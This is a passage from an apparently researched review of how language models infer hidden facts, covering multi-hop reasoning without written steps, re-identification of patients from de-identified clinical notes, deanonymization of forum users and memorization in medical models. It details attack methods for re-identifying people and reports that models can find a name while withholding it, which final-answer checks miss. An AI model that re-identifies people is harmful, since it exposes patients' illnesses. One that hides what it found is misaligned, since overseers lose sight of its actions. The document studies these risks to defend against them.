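| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on questions that required linking four facts in a row. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which contain no information about the question but give the model more text to process before it has to answer. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning directly, so he used a workaround, and he estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden written reasoning had greatly inflated its score.

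Many of these chains pass through a number or a year, the kind of intermediate fact that models failed on in 2024. The questions differ from those used then, so the scores are not directly comparable, but Gemini 3 Pro did much better than GPT-4 when both answered the same questions. Evans calls Greenblatt's work a notable update on earlier research.

*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, September 2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 questions. OpenAI's system reported that neither model used written reasoning. Four of the questions lead to the same chemical element, each starting one step further back than the last. The shortest starts from Belgrade and requires the model to identify the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname and find the element with that atomic number.

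| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube, on which Belgrade is the capital farthest downstream | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, a German city on the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein, who was born in Ulm | 20% | 0% |

These are among the most striking examples, and Subramani describes the test as unsystematic. Still, Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions. Subramani had made up many of them, so Astra is unlikely to have memorized the answers. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle chains of four or five facts, including fairly obscure ones, compared with two or three for Sol.

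Part of the reason may be that Astra runs its calculations through some layers more than once. Subramani suggests that this gives it several chances to recall a fact and use it to find the next. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that some changes to a model's design, and better prediction of text in general, improve reasoning without written steps. If so, silent inference will probably keep improving even without developers trying to improve it.

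These questions test only part of what a model would need to infer a secret. Each chain consists of well-established facts, and the question specifies which ones to look for. With a patient's record, the model has to weigh clues that may or may not matter. The 2024 coin task was closer to this, and the models' direct answers were poor.

### Agents that write and search

Someone looking for a hidden fact has no reason to stop a model from writing out its reasoning. When Greenblatt let Claude Opus 4.5 do so, it answered 96.8% of the questions correctly, and over 95% at every chain length. Without written reasoning, it did worse than Opus 4, which answered only 31% correctly on the shortest chains. Opus 4.5 could recall 99.7% of the individual facts, so without written reasoning it mostly failed to connect them. Writing down each result solves this because the model can read what it has written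 and has to recall only one more fact at a time.

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as search and code. If an agent had access to the documents about City 50337, it could collect the distances and run a short program to find the place that fits them best. This would work as well for Ankara as for Paris, because the calculation does not depend on how famous the city is. An agent could also look up two obscure facts one after the other, even if a model could not combine them from memory. The weaknesses that Treutlein, Balesni and their colleagues found in 2024 therefore offer little protection against someone whose agent can access the clues.

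The clues still have to be available and strong enough to support the inference. Written reasoning also helps people trying to prevent misuse, because a company can read it and see which facts the agent combined. Inference without written reasoning is harder to detect. It also matters when a model has to rely on its training alone, for instance when a developer has filtered dangerous documents out of the training text or used unlearning to suppress what the model learned from them.

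A discovery in biology shows that agents can find new things by searching, and that it can be hard to establish where a result came from. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, or nearly 20,000 hours in total if every agent ran the whole time, and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists have adapted to edit genes. As of early October, the system's function was unknown, and the discovery was a lead that needed further investigation, like Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease.

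CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported a dispute over the finding. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. According to *The New York Times* in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic had said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

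If Claude had trained on the Copenhagen team's conversations, it might have repeated what it had memorized. Anthropic's statement, if accurate, rules this out. If Anthropic's staff had steered the agents towards the right part of the data, people would have done part of the inference, as with Swanson and Smalheiser's program, which left an expert to choose among the candidates. If the agents had chosen where to look and recognised the system themselves, the case would be strong evidence that a large group of agents can find relationships that no published document states.

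Two groups that search similar data may well find the same thing, so the Copenhagen team's earlier, similar result does not count against this last possibility. To choose between the explanations, an outsider would need the instructions that Anthropic's staff gave the agents and a record of what the agents read and wrote. Such records can exist because the agents worked in text. When a model reaches a conclusion without writing out its steps, researchers have to rely on carefully designed questions like those about Belgrade and the Danube.

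## What can be inferred about patients from records without identifiers

A hospital note gives a model much more information than a trivia question does. After software removes the name, address and dates, the note may still mention a job, a hobby, a divorce and 20 years of illness. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model could infer from such notes by trying to re-identify patients of their own hospital system.

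### Pregnant and fond of dressage

In one example, a note includes a patient's birth date and ZIP code, along with the details that the patient is pregnant and loves dressage, a form of competitive riding. After software deletes the birth date and ZIP code, a reader can still infer from the pregnancy that the patient is a woman of childbearing age, which narrows down the birth date. Dressage is expensive, so she probably lives in an affluent area, which narrows down the ZIP code.

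Jiang and colleagues draw this as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first helps cause the second. Arrows run from the patient's identity (who she is and how she lives) to three kinds of facts: identifiers such as her ZIP code, medical facts such as her pregnancy, and facts that nobody treats as sensitive, such as her riding dressage. Arrows also run from all three to the note. De-identification removes only the arrow from the identifiers to the note. The pregnancy and the riding stay in the note, and because they share a cause with the ZIP code, they still carry information about it. A reader can use the riding to infer the patient's circumstances, and use those to infer where she lives.

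The graph is a more exact version of the argument from traces, but neither shows how strong the traces are. For example, few people ride dressage, but they live in many different ZIP codes, so the hobby may be only weak evidence of where a patient lives.

### Guessing the borough

The researchers collected 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a large hospital system in New York City, and removed the identifiers with Philter, a widely used free program. They trained a language model called BERT on the notes of 80% of the patients and used another 10% to choose the best version. They tested it on the notes of the remaining 10%, about 17,000 people.

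Jiang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model to predict each of six attributes: the patient's sex, the borough they lived in, whether their ZIP code was richer or poorer than the median, whether their insurance was public or private, and the year and month of the note. They chose these as rough substitutes for sex, birth date and ZIP code, which Sweeney had used to identify people.

The model predicted all six attributes better than chance, even when trained on only 1,000 notes. It identified the patient's sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time, which is unsurprising because the notes are full of pronouns and sex-specific conditions. The signal was weakest for the month of the note.

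The researchers compared how well the model predicted a patient's borough with different amounts of text. They scored it by AUROC, which measures how well a model tells groups apart, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. A score of 78% means roughly that, given one patient who lives in Brooklyn and one who doesn't, the model gives the Brooklyn patient the higher chance of living there 78% of the time.

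| What the model read | AUROC for borough |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 50% |
| The diagnosis alone | 58.57% |
| The note after de-identification | 78.35% |
| The full note, with identifiers | 82.78% |

A diagnosis helps indicate where a patient lives because illness, age and wealth vary across the city. The share of patients on public insurance, for instance, ranged from 6% to 88% across ZIP codes.

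Jiang and colleagues emphasise that the last two scores are only 4.43 points apart, and conclude that most of the risk comes from material that hospitals consider safe to share. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an address reveals the borough, and a model should have scored close to 100% if every full note contained an address it could read. The score of 82.78% suggests that many notes contained no address, or that the model often failed to use it. If the model was ignoring addresses, deleting them could not have lowered its score much.

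Some of the signal may also come from the hospital rather than the patient. The notes came from three sites, and knowing which site a note came from gives a good clue to where the patient lives. De-identification software often misses local abbreviations and building names, as the tests at the Texas children's hospital showed. Better software could remove those clues but not the illness. The diagnosis-only score is the best evidence for the paper's main claim because it avoids most of the clues about the hospital, but it is only modestly better than guessing.

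Even a perfect score would not name anyone, since Brooklyn alone has more than 2.5 million residents.

### From six attributes to a name

The simulated attacker also has a list of named patients that gives all six attributes for each person. The attacker keeps everyone who matches the model's predictions and picks one of them at random. The attacker can accept more than one value for an attribute. Keeping the two most likely boroughs instead of one, for example, makes the group more likely to include the right patient but also larger. The chance of success is the chance that the patient is in the group, divided by the number of people in it. If the group has a 10% chance of including the patient and contains 30 people, the attacker is right about 0.33% of the time.

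The researchers tried every combination of loose and strict predictions, and the best one succeeded 0.34% of the time. An attacker who ignored the notes and guessed the most common values succeeded at most 0.0091% of the time. The de-identified notes therefore made the attacker about 37 times as likely to be right.

In a database of 50,000 patients, about the size of the MIMIC-IV collection of intensive-care records, correctly naming 0.34% means naming 170 people. Guessing from common values would correctly name four or five. But to get the 170 correct names, the attacker has to guess a name for every record, which also produces 49,830 wrong names, with no way to tell which are correct. A blackmailer could do little with such a list, but an employer or insurer who believed it could do a lot of harm, nearly all of it to people matched with a stranger's illness.

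The risk also varies widely between patients around this average. A patient whose combination of six attributes is unique is exposed whenever the model predicts all six correctly, while one who shares that combination with 100 others is barely exposed. The attacker can see how many people share each combination and could concentrate on the rarest.

### Whether 0.34% is too low or too high

The figure may be too low because the model was weak. Google released BERT in 2018, and the version used here has 110 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest current models have thousands of times as many. A newer model would probably predict borough and income better, but it could not predict sex much better, and it could not identify a note's month if the note contained no trace of it.

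A newer model would gain more by using details that the six attributes leave out. This attack uses dressage only as a hint about income, but an agent with web access could look for the patient in the published results of riding competitions. Jiang and colleagues mention this kind of attack as a reason to think the real risk is higher.

Other assumptions make the figure too high. The researchers assume the attacker has a complete list of patients, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The list also has to show when each patient's note was written and how the patient was insured. A voter list has names, addresses and birth dates, but not hospital visits. Only a hospital, an insurer or someone who had stolen their files is likely to have such a list. The attacker also needs notes with known attributes to train the model on, preferably from the same hospital. The 0.34% figure is also the best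 result from many combinations, chosen after the researchers had seen how each one performed.

The success rate also depends on the length of the list, which the paper does not state. If the list were twice as long, each matching group would be about twice as large, and the success rate would fall by half.

Jiang and colleagues' national estimate does not work because it assumes that the attack's success rate would stay the same in a much larger population. They apply a rate of 0.34% to the 278 million Americans who live in urban areas and warn that accepting such a risk would expose "over 800,000 individuals" (the multiplication gives about 945,000). The six attributes have 2 × 6 × 10 × 12 × 2 × 2 = 5,760 possible combinations. Suppose the attacker predicts all six perfectly and has one note for each person. If 100 people share a combination, each of the attacker's 100 picks has a 1-in-100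 chance of being right, so the attacker can expect to name one person correctly. The same is true of a group of any size. The attack could therefore be expected to name at most 5,760 people correctly, whether the list contained 50,000 people or 278 million.

Attackers could identify more patients by targeting each hospital separately, but they would need a patient list and training notes for each one. The estimate of 800,000 is not worth using.

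The paper's recommendations do not depend on it. Jiang and colleagues want tighter control over riskier data, regular audits of who has access, and a warning to patients that de-identification reduces risk without guaranteeing anonymity. Ford and colleagues disagree about the size of the risk, which they consider very low, but they also favour controlled access.

### Heart-failure notes in 2024

An earlier attack in the same city succeeded much more often. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) trained a model to match notes about heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine to a database of several thousand patient profiles. They masked the notes with three de-identification programs in turn. Even after the best program had hidden more than a fifth of the text, the model matched 9% of notes to the right patient. About half of the correct matches among heavily masked notes relied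 on quasi-identifiers, such as a combination of age, sex and home city that only one patient in the database had.

The attacker had several advantages. The list was short, and its profiles could include a birth date, a street address and a medical record number. The researchers also selected notes in which many of these details appeared. An early version of their system, which used the first note in each patient's file, was right only 5% of the time. The 9% figure therefore applies to notes with unusually many identifying details. The two studies do not show that de-identification had improved 26-fold by 2026.

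### Looking for a particular patient

In both of these attacks, the attacker has a note and wants to identify the patient. A neighbour, colleague or former partner would instead be looking for a particular patient's note, which can be easier because they already know things about the patient.

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested how much could be inferred from short patient descriptions without identifiers. They removed the identifiers with a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure service, then gave a simulated attacker three reworded facts from each original description. The attacker's software searched the de-identified collection for the best match. By their measure, 74% of the information in the originals could still be inferred.

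That figure sounds worse than it is, because the information includes symptoms and test results, which the tool is supposed to leave in place. The descriptions also came from US medical licensing exam questions, not real patients' files. Still, the result suggests that someone who knows three facts about a patient can often find a detailed record and read the rest.

Xin and colleagues also replaced the descriptions with artificial ones, written by a model trained on the originals. This reduced the share of inferable information to 48%. Adding differential privacy during training gave the best protection but made the text almost useless. Another model did worse on the exam questions with these descriptions than with no description of the patient. For this collection and this method, at least, Ohm was right that data could be useful or anonymous but not both.

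Doctors can create a similar risk when they ask a chatbot for advice about a patient. In *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated doctors who reveal a case one detail at a time, as they would to a colleague. The simulation used 133,262 artificial patients and up to 11 details that Safe Harbor permits, including age to the nearest decade, race, marital status, main illness and main drug.

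Knowing a typical patient's age to the decade left about 13,700 matching records. By the end, 79.9% of patients had fewer than five matches, and 64.6% matched only their own record. It usually took about seven details to get below five matches, or four if the doctor began with the rarest.

Weatherhead and colleagues point out that a unique record does not by itself identify a patient. An attacker would need the conversation and another database that listed the same medical details next to names. The simulated population was also small, and in a larger one more people would share each combination of details. Still, a doctor who leaves the name out of every message may not notice how much the messages reveal together. The legal position is unclear because Safe Harbor's "actual knowledge" condition is hard to apply to a doctor who knows who the patient is.

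### From forum posts to clinical notes

The strongest evidence about current models comes from online text rather than medicine. Lermen and colleagues removed names and other direct identifiers from accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, then tested whether software built on language models could match people's LinkedIn profiles to those accounts. With 1,000 accounts, the software found the right one for 68% of people, and 90% of the links it proposed were correct. With 89,000 accounts, it found the right one for 55%. An older method that did not use language models for the matching found 0.1%.

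This is a more dangerous kind of result than 0.34% because the software gives no name when its confidence is low, so an attacker can trust most of the names it does give. Its success rate also falls slowly as the number of candidates grows, because years of forum posts contain enough unusual details to tell many people apart. In the NYU attack, a list 89 times as long would cut the success rate to about an 89th of what it was, because six broad attributes cannot separate that many people.

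Lermen and colleagues also tried to name scientists whom Anthropic had interviewed about their use of AI. Anthropic had published 125 of these interviews after removing some identifying details. The researchers picked 33 in which the scientists discussed their past research. Their software named 11 people, and nine of the names appeared to be correct. The researchers caution that they had to judge this by hand because nobody has published the true names.

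Scientists are easy to identify because they describe work they have published under their own names. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried to identify the interviewees in all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection, which also covers people in other jobs, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They also generated 822 artificial interviews from the public web pages of real people, so they could check every answer. The five best configurations of model and search tool correctly identified 47–48% of these people.

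Identification depended most on whether the web contained a page about the person. When such a page appeared in the search results, the models identified the person correctly more than 88% of the time, so interpreting the clues is no longer the main difficulty.

Most patients have some protection because little of what is in their notes appears online next to their names. In another of the forum tests, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's comments about films into two sets and tried to match them. At 90% precision, their software matched 3.1% of users whose sets had only one film in common, but 48.1% of those whose sets shared ten or more. For a patient, the equivalent of a shared film is a fact that appears both in the notes and on a public page that names them. A job, a car accident or an appeal for money to pay for treatment might appear in both, but blood tests and drug doses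 almost never do.

These results therefore apply best to patients who have a public life or have written about their illness, and poorly to those whose notes describe little beyond an ordinary illness. The forum results may be too high even for forum users, because many of the test accounts belonged to people who had openly linked them to their real names and so may have been less careful about what they posted. Neither team tested clinical notes. To run such a test on the open web, a hospital would have to send details from real patients' notes to a search engine, which would itself disclose them.

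Unusual details in notes are a bigger problem than they used to be. Ford and colleagues argue that an intruder could exploit such details, like a patient living on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift, for only one patient at a time. This limit gave patients strong protection when each attempt took an investigator hours. The software that searched the web for forum users cost $1 to $4 per person, so trying to identify all 50,000 patients in a database would cost $50,000 to $200,000. Most attempts would probably fail, but a criminal group or a data broker could afford them.

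Several notes about the same patient are riskier than one. Ford and colleagues describe a study of a year's discharge summaries from three Edinburgh hospitals. The study found that facts such as a divorce or the ages of someone's children would not reveal the patient on their own, but that linking a patient's records increased the risk. Patients with long illnesses have the most notes, and their records are often the ones researchers most want.

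Companies can tell their models not to name people, but a model may still identify someone and withhold the name. In one of Wen and Li's tests, an instruction to protect privacy reduced correct identifications from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it while searching, which a company would miss if it checked only the final answers.

### Measuring the risk of a single note

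The risk depends on the note, the list and the attacker, so one percentage for a whole database is a poor guide to any one patient's risk. In *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the risk separately for each document.

A hospital using this method would first run a simulated attack on notes whose patients it knows. For each note, the attack ranks the people on a list from most to least likely, and the hospital records the right patient's rank. With 99 such notes, it would sort these ranks from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cutoff. For a new note, it would keep everyone down to that rank. If the new note is similar to the earlier ones, this group will include the right patient at least 90% of the time.

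The hospital can then count the people who are left. If there are 10,000, the note is fairly safe from that attack. If there are three, the hospital should remove more details or withhold the note.

The 90% figure is an average over many notes, so it may not hold for a particular note, and it applies only to the attack the hospital simulated. The hospital would have to recalculate it for an attack that used a better model, a longer list or a new source of information, and by then it would be too late to protect notes it had already published.

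The paper compares its approach with guidance from Ontario's privacy commissioner, which uses a risk limit of 9%. The 0.34% from NYU is far below this limit, and the 9% from Weill Cornell is at it. Both are averages, though, so some patients' risk could be many times higher.

### Relatives

Notes can also expose the patient's relatives. Doctors routinely record family history, and although Safe Harbor requires hospitals to remove relatives' names, a remark that the patient's mother had breast cancer at 44 can stay in. Anyone who identifies the patient then learns the mother's diagnosis, even if she has never been a patient at that hospital.

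A reader can also use the note to infer facts about the patient's relatives. If a newborn is treated for opioid withdrawal, the mother almost certainly took opioids during pregnancy, perhaps on prescription. If a child has cystic fibrosis, both parents almost certainly carry the gene for it.

Combining two records can reveal a family secret that neither contains. A parent with blood type O almost never has a child with type AB. If a man's record lists type O and his son's lists AB, anyone who knows whose records they are can infer that the two are probably not biologically related. The Columbia researchers' work on emergency contacts shows that hospitals often hold the information needed to link such records.

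Some of these clues are extremely strong. Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, affects roughly 1 person in 10,000, but a child of someone who has it has a 50% chance of inheriting it. If an attacker knows that a record of Huntington's belongs to a certain man, his daughter's risk is therefore about 50%. But the inference about the daughter can be no more reliable than the identification of her father, so if the attacker picked his name by a method that is right 0.34% of the time, her risk is only about 0.18%.

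Family ties also make it harder to decide what counts as a successful attack. Morris and colleagues counted a note as protected if their model's first choice was the wrong person. They note that a parent and child may have similar names and addresses, so the model could match a child's note to the parent, and they ask whether such a note is really de-identified. A mistaken match of this kind gives the family little protection. An attacker who has found the right household has only a few people left to choose from, and one who stops at the parent will attribute the child's illness to the wrong person. Neither this study nor the one at NYU measured how often a note exposed a relative, so their figures of 9% and 0.34% don't include this harm.

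## Whether models trained on patient records infer or remember

In the New York attacks, the attacker already had a note and used a model to work out whose it was. A model trained on patients' notes may reveal an illness even to someone who has no note. Suppose such a model generates a statement that a named man has HIV. It may be repeating information stored from his notes, or it may have inferred the illness from his age, medication or clinic. Leaving his notes out of the training data would have prevented only the repetition, because a model can infer an illness in people whose notes it was not trained on.

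Researchers can separate memory from inference by comparing a model's accuracy on patients in its training data with its accuracy on similar patients outside it. Inference should work equally well on both groups, while memory can help only with patients in the training data. Jiang and colleagues tested their model on patients it had not trained on, so its predictions about borough and income were inferences.

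### Little leakage from an early model

The first tests of models trained on clinical notes found almost no memory of individual patients. *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) tested versions of BERT trained on intensive-care notes from MIMIC. The real names had already been removed from the notes, so the researchers inserted invented ones. They then gave the model a patient's name and used its output to rank possible diagnoses by likelihood.

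The standard version had an AUROC of 0.61, which is better than chance. But a list that ranked diagnoses by how common they are, without using the name, scored 0.93, so an attacker would have done better to ignore the model. The model's result barely changed when the researchers put the patient's name in front of every sentence in the training notes. They also trained a second program to read diagnoses from BERT's internal representation of a name and a condition. It scored well, but slightly better without the name, so it had mostly learned which conditions are common.

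Lehman and colleagues warned against taking much comfort from this. Only about a tenth of the notes they used mentioned the patient's name, so the model had few chances to connect a name to an illness. BERT also learns by filling in missing words, and they expected more memorization from larger models that learn by continuing a text. They advised researchers to release only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

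### From an appointment reminder to a diagnosis

Five years later, a larger model of the second kind did leak. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) continued training Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients. The notes came from 192 small family practices across 44 US states and still contained names and dates. Half the patients had records spanning at least 3.8 years.

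The researchers tested the model with six levels of attacker knowledge about a patient. At the lowest level, the attacker knows only what an acquaintance might know, such as age, sex, marital status, occupation and number of children. The second level adds the patient's name, and the third adds a partial list of medications. At the fourth, the attacker has the patient's name and birth date and the date, doctor and practice for the latest appointment. Billing staff know these details, and a relative who sees a reminder might too. The last two levels add parts of the note itself. At each level, the model wrote a note about the patient, and the researchers checked whether it disclosed any of six sensitive facts: depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, HIV or an abortion.

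For each of the six diagnoses, the researchers assembled 400 patients in four groups of 100, matched by age, sex and number of notes. The model had been trained on the notes of two groups, one with the diagnosis and one without. The other two groups were divided the same way, but the model had never seen their notes. If the model had merely inferred that women of a certain age are more likely to have had an abortion, it would have done as well on the unseen patients as on the others.

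| What the attacker knew | Mean AUROC for patients in the training data | Advantage over matched patients outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| Public facts and name | 0.568 | 0.020 |
| Public facts, name and medications | 0.593 | 0.024 |
| Appointment details | 0.739 | 0.223 |

With public facts alone, the model did about as well as guessing. With appointment details, it scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. Subtracting the advantage for patients in the training data from the mean score leaves about 0.52 for patients outside it, so almost all of the model's success came from memorization. Adding parts of the note did not raise the mean further.

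The jump between the third and fourth levels may reflect how closely the request resembles the training documents, as well as how much the attacker knows. Notes in this collection open with the appointment details, so a request containing them looks like the start of a note the model was trained to continue. A list of medications may tell a human reader more about a patient's health, but it is less effective at prompting this model to recall a note.

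### How reliable the disclosures were

The scores for abortion and HIV rest on few patients, because Ronaghi and colleagues counted only the outputs that stated whether the patient had the diagnosis. With appointment details, this left 76 of 200 patients for abortion, of whom about 64 had had one and 12 had not. The plausible range is 0.84 to 0.98 for the abortion score of 0.91, and 0.70 to 0.93 for the HIV score. The scores also leave out how often the model raised the subject of abortion. It did so for well over half the patients who had had one and for only about an eighth of the others, so an attacker could learn something from the mention alone.

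When the model stated that a patient had HIV, it was always right, and for abortion it was right 98% of the time. An attacker could not expect this accuracy in an ordinary population, because nearly half the test patients had the diagnosis in question, while fewer than 1 in 100 patients in the training data had HIV. Suppose the model wrongly attributed HIV to 1% of the people without it. A test of about 100 such people might not reveal this error rate, but among 10,000 patients the model would wrongly name about 99 people, when fewer than 100 actually had HIV.

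GPT-5 labeled whether each output disclosed a diagnosis, and it gave too many positive labels. When a person checked 300 of its labels, 19 of the 51 positive ones were wrong, mostly because GPT-5 had treated a symptom as proof of an illness. The researchers then reviewed every positive label that relied only on symptoms and reversed 82% of those for the tested model's outputs. The published scores include these corrections. The matching was also imperfect for HIV. The proportions of men and women with the virus differed noticeably between the patients in the training data and those outside it, so the size of the HIV advantage, 0.32, is less certain than the overall pattern.

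### Copied notes and standard phrases

The model also reproduced passages word for word. When prompted with appointment details, 95.9% of its outputs contained at least one run of 30 tokens (words or parts of words) from the patient's own notes. Those outputs drew on an average of 2.81 different notes, although the attacker knew about only one visit.

Much of this text revealed nothing about individual patients. Of the memorized tokens, 36% came from templates, such as section headings and standard lists of symptoms the patient does not have. In the section where doctors go through symptoms organ by organ, the share was about 87.5%. About 45% of the memorized passages appeared in more than one patient's notes, and about 5% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. A test that counted every copied passage as a privacy breach would therefore greatly exaggerate the harm.

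Repetition within one patient's file is more dangerous. Doctors often copy an earlier note into a new one, so the same history appears repeatedly in the training data. Among the passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% occurred in several of that patient's notes. People with long illnesses are already easier to identify because they have many notes, and those notes also give a model more chances to memorize their history.

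The training method probably made the leakage worse. The model went through the notes three times. Its errors on notes from patients kept out of training were lowest after the first pass and rose after each of the next two, while its errors on the training notes kept falling, which is a common sign that a model has begun to memorize. Ronaghi and colleagues tested the model after the third pass. Stopping after the first would have produced a model that worked better on new patients' notes and probably remembered less about the patients in the training data.

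Other choices limit what the result shows about real products. The notes kept their identifiers, and a patient's name would have been a much weaker cue if names had been removed. The researchers included only patients with at least one of the six diagnoses, to study the people whom leaks would hurt most. They tested one model and did not give it the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. That training might stop it from reciting notes, or make it more likely to answer questions about a patient. The study is strong evidence that a clinical language model can remember individual patients, but it does not indicate how often models in hospitals do.

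### Records made of codes

Some medical models are trained only on structured records, in which each diagnosis, drug and test result is a standard code, and they predict which codes come next. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested one such model, EHRMamba2, which they had trained on de-identified records from MIMIC-IV. They had the model continue patients' records, after removing codes that would reveal the answer, and checked the output for infectious diseases, substance abuse and mental illness.

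Given only a patient's age, the model had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.62 for the three groups of conditions. Given the first 50 codes in the record, it reached 0.72 to 0.75. This is close to the 0.739 in the family-practice study, but inference is the more likely explanation here. For one record that included a very low count of a type of immune cell, the model often predicted HIV, which a doctor would also have suspected.

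Tonekaboni and colleagues had no matched group of unseen patients for this test, so they instead checked for memorization by changing a patient's age and leaving the rest of the record alone. If a model predicts hepatitis C for a patient of 52 but not for an otherwise identical patient of 51 or 53, it has probably memorized that individual's record. In the two examples they describe in detail, the prediction held for people of similar ages, which suggests that the model learned a general pattern.

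Some cases are still hard to classify. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations for a 48-year-old who had a history of falls and went home soon after arriving at the emergency department. The researchers flagged this as possible memorization because they saw no relevant clue in the record. However, heavy drinking is a common cause of falls, so the model may have made a weak but reasonable inference.

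Another test used membership inference, which means determining whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. Across 10,000 records, the model's scores did not differ significantly between records in the training data and records outside it. That is reassuring about the typical patient, but the result would be nearly the same if a few patients were exposed.

### Average risk and individual risk

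*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) measured membership inference for each patient separately. The study used seven datasets, which included chest X-rays, mammograms, skin photographs, retinal images, heart tracings and emergency-department records. It tested diagnostic models, not language models. A diagnostic model takes an image or a set of measurements and returns a probability, such as a 78% chance of pneumonia.

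Membership inference works on these models because they tend to be slightly more confident about records they trained on. To measure how much this exposes each patient, the researchers trained 200 models per dataset, each on a random half of the patients. For any given record, about 100 models had seen it and 100 had not. The researchers compared the confidence of the two sets and calculated

AUROC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²)),

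where m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence of models that had seen the record, m₀ and s₀ are the same for models that had not, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The score is the chance that a model that saw the record is more confident about it than one that did not. If both sets have the same standard deviation and their means are one standard deviation apart, the score is 0.76. At 2.3 standard deviations, it is 0.95. Each patient's score was that of their most exposed record.

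Across whole datasets, the attack did little better than guessing, but for a small number of patients it was almost always right. Knolle told Physics World for *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning." An average can easily hide the risk to these patients. For example, if the attack scores a perfect 1 for 10 patients in 1,000 and 0.5, the same as guessing, for the other 990, its average score is 0.505.

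Larger models exposed more people. None of the skin photographs had a score of 0.95 or more with the smallest model, but about one in ten did with a much larger one, which was also much better at diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues think the exposure and the better diagnosis are connected, because a model that does well on unusual cases may have to memorize some of them.

Patients from small groups were often more exposed. The researchers compared the most vulnerable 1% of records in each dataset with the rest. In the emergency records, patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, appeared in that 1% more than twice as often as expected, and Black patients 31% more often. Mammograms with a finding suspicious for cancer appeared nearly 13 times as often as expected, although the model was trained to judge breast density and was not given labels showing which images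 contained tumours. Group size explains only part of this, since its correlation with risk was weak to moderate.

### When membership reveals an illness

Membership in a training set can reveal a patient's diagnosis if the model learned only from people with one disease. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a published model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Membership in its training set shows that someone has cancer, which the blood tests do not show. Everyone in the training data of Ronaghi and colleagues' model had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, so membership there would also be revealing. Membership may be harmless if a model learned from everyone who visited a large hospital, because an attacker who finds a patient among them learns only that the patient went there.

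The attack therefore combines memory and inference. The model's confidence shows that it remembers a record, and the attacker infers the illness from what all the training patients had in common. TUM's *Study reveals privacy risks in medical AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical former cancer patient who donates data to research and years later pays more for insurance because an insurer has learned of the cancer through such an attack.

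An attacker must already have at least part of the patient's record, which rules out most strangers. For some emergency patients, though, age, sex, main complaint and vital signs were enough. The attacker also needs access to the model and usually a similar model for comparison. Knolle and colleagues tried the attack on two publicly available chest X-ray models, using a third for comparison, and it got overall scores of 0.61 and 0.65. Those scores may overstate how well the attack works, because the X-rays used in training came from different hospitals than the X-rays that weren't, and the attack may partly have told the hospitals apart.

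Researchers don't yet know whether language models expose the same kinds of patients. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* cites evidence that these models memorize rare sequences at much higher rates than common ones, which would put patients with unusual histories at risk. The copied notes in family practices suggest that repetition also matters.

### Patients who return

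Memory can also harm patients even when nobody attacks the model. A follow-up paper, *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026), tested models on later records of patients whose earlier records were in the training data. If a woman's earlier heart tracings were all normal, a model trained on them might underestimate the probability of a heart attack when she came back with one.

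In simulations, models missed more new conditions in patients whose records they had trained on than did similar models trained without those records. When a patient's health had not changed, models that remembered the patient looked more accurate than they were. The effect was small for most records, but for a few it shifted the predicted probability by more than 70 percentage points. In one collection, it was still detectable after more than 25 years. The number of missed diagnoses was modest, and the simulations included no doctor who might have caught them.

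De-identification makes this harder to fix, because once a hospital has removed the names from its training data, it cannot easily tell which returning patients have records in that data.

### Limiting what a model can learn from one patient

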